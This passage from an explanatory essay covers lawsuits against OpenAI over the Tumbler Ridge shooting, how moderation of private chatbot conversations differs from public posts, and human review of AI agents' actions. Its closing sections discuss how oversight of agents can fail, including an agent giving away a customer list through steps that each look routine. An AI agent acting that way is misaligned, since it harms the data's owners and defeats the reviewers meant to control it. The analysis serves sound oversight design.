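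Publishing numbers would be easier. The same page shows 28 emergency requests from governments to OpenAI for data in those six months, up from 10 in the second half of 2025, when OpenAI disclosed data in one case. The page gives no figure for the reports OpenAI makes to police about violence, although O'Leary had promised to work on transparency about them. A legislator with that number, and the share of reports that police found useful, could replace the invented figures in the table above with real ones.

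### The lawsuits in California

Families of victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI on 29 April 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), they claim the company was negligent because its system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". If that label is accurate, it seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that it found no credible and imminent planning, though a classifier's category is not a reviewer's finding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had sent the town a letter of apology earlier that month.

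Another 30 plaintiffs sued OpenAI in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. The 30 plaintiffs allege that executives put the company's image ahead of safety. The Oversight Board had a similar worry about cross-check.

OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss the families' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the shooting involves local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records are in the province. Sharma answers that the decision not to call the police was made in the United States. Both points are true, since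 the alleged mistake and its consequences occurred in different countries. A ruling on where to hold the trial would not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to report the user.

That duty may be hard to establish. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, a commentary on the province's plans, the lawyer Lee calls the legal theory new and the obstacles real. The plaintiffs will presumably also have to show that a report would have made a difference, and OpenAI can point to what the police already knew.

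### How private conversations differ from public posts

The Wall Street Journal presents the case as part of an old debate among online platforms, which AI companies now face too, about when to alert police to a user. The review procedure is similar, since people at both kinds of company check a classifier's alarm against a written rule. The companies differ more in how harm happens and who can notice a mistake. The comparisons below are inferences from how each system works, not measured results. They include AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks themselves, such as sending email or paying bills.

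| | Public post | Private conversation | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of harm | People see the post | The user acts on it later, or the model gives harmful help | The action itself |
| Reversing a mistake | The post can return, but most of its audience has moved on | OpenAI can reopen an account but can't undo a police visit | Easy for an edited draft, often impossible for a payment |
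| Time for review | Short, because most views come early | Anything from minutes to months, and the reviewer can't tell which | As long as the operator will wait, if the system holds the action |
| Who can complain | The author, other users and outside groups | The banned user | The person who set the task, and outsiders if they notice |
| Safety of waiting | Depends on whether the post stays up | Unsafe if an attack is near | Usually safe if the action is on hold |

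Platforms rank posts for review partly by how fast they are spreading. Private conversations have no audience, so AI developers lack that signal and have to rank cases by severity and by how likely the user is to act, which is the hardest thing to estimate from text. Lykouris and Weng's method ties harm to views, so it would assign no harm to a threat made only in a ChatGPT conversation.

Sixty-two people reported the monkey emoji comment that Meta's classifier had missed, but no bystander can report a threat that OpenAI's classifier misses in a user's conversation, and the person being threatened doesn't know that the conversation exists. Appeals can reveal wrongful bans, but no complaint would reveal a wrongful decision not to call the police. The company is likely to learn of that mistake only after somebody gets hurt, and only if it connects the attack to an account.

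On a social network, random audits of public posts could find errors that nobody disputes without intruding on anyone. At an AI developer, random audits would require staff to read the private conversations of people who have done nothing to attract attention. A developer could avoid most of this intrusion by auditing only the flagged cases that its reviewers dismissed or closed with a ban. Someone has already read those cases, and the June 2025 decision would have been among them. Such an audit would not find threats that the classifier never flagged.

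### Holding an agent's action for review

Agents are better suited to review than either, because software can stop most of their actions before they happen. The equivalent of cross-check's delays would be to let an agent transfer money and ask someone afterwards whether it should have. Holding the transfer for review delays it, and the request can lapse if nobody reviews it in time.

That default is not always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and one that defends a computer network can't wait through a weekend for permission to block an intruder. For such tasks, the operator has to decide in advance what the agent may do alone and where it can stop without causing damage.

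Speed is a bigger obstacle to reviewing agents' actions than to reviewing posts. An agent that takes one action every five seconds takes 720 an hour, while a reviewer who spends 72 seconds on each decision gets through 50. Checking every action would take more than 14 reviewers per agent. If nearly all the actions are harmless, reviewers will also get used to approving them and may approve a harmful one.

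The system therefore has to choose which actions to hold for review. A simple written rule can cover more cases here than in content moderation, because many irreversible actions, such as paying, publishing, sending and deleting, are easy to identify. A program can detect a payment whatever the agent's reason for making it, whereas Meta's software could not distinguish a breast cancer campaign from other nudity without the caption. The rule will still hold some trivial deletions and allow some small settings changes that later cause serious damage. A classifier could look for such cases, but with the same risk of high-confidence errors as on a social network.

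Reviewers can also miss harm when they judge actions one at a time. OpenAI says that a single message in a conversation may seem harmless while a longer pattern suggests something worse, and this probably applies to agents as well. Copying a customer list may be routine, and so may sending a file to an outside address, but a reviewer who approves each step separately may not realise that the agent has given away the list. To catch this, the reviewer needs the history of the task and far more than the 72 seconds to read it.
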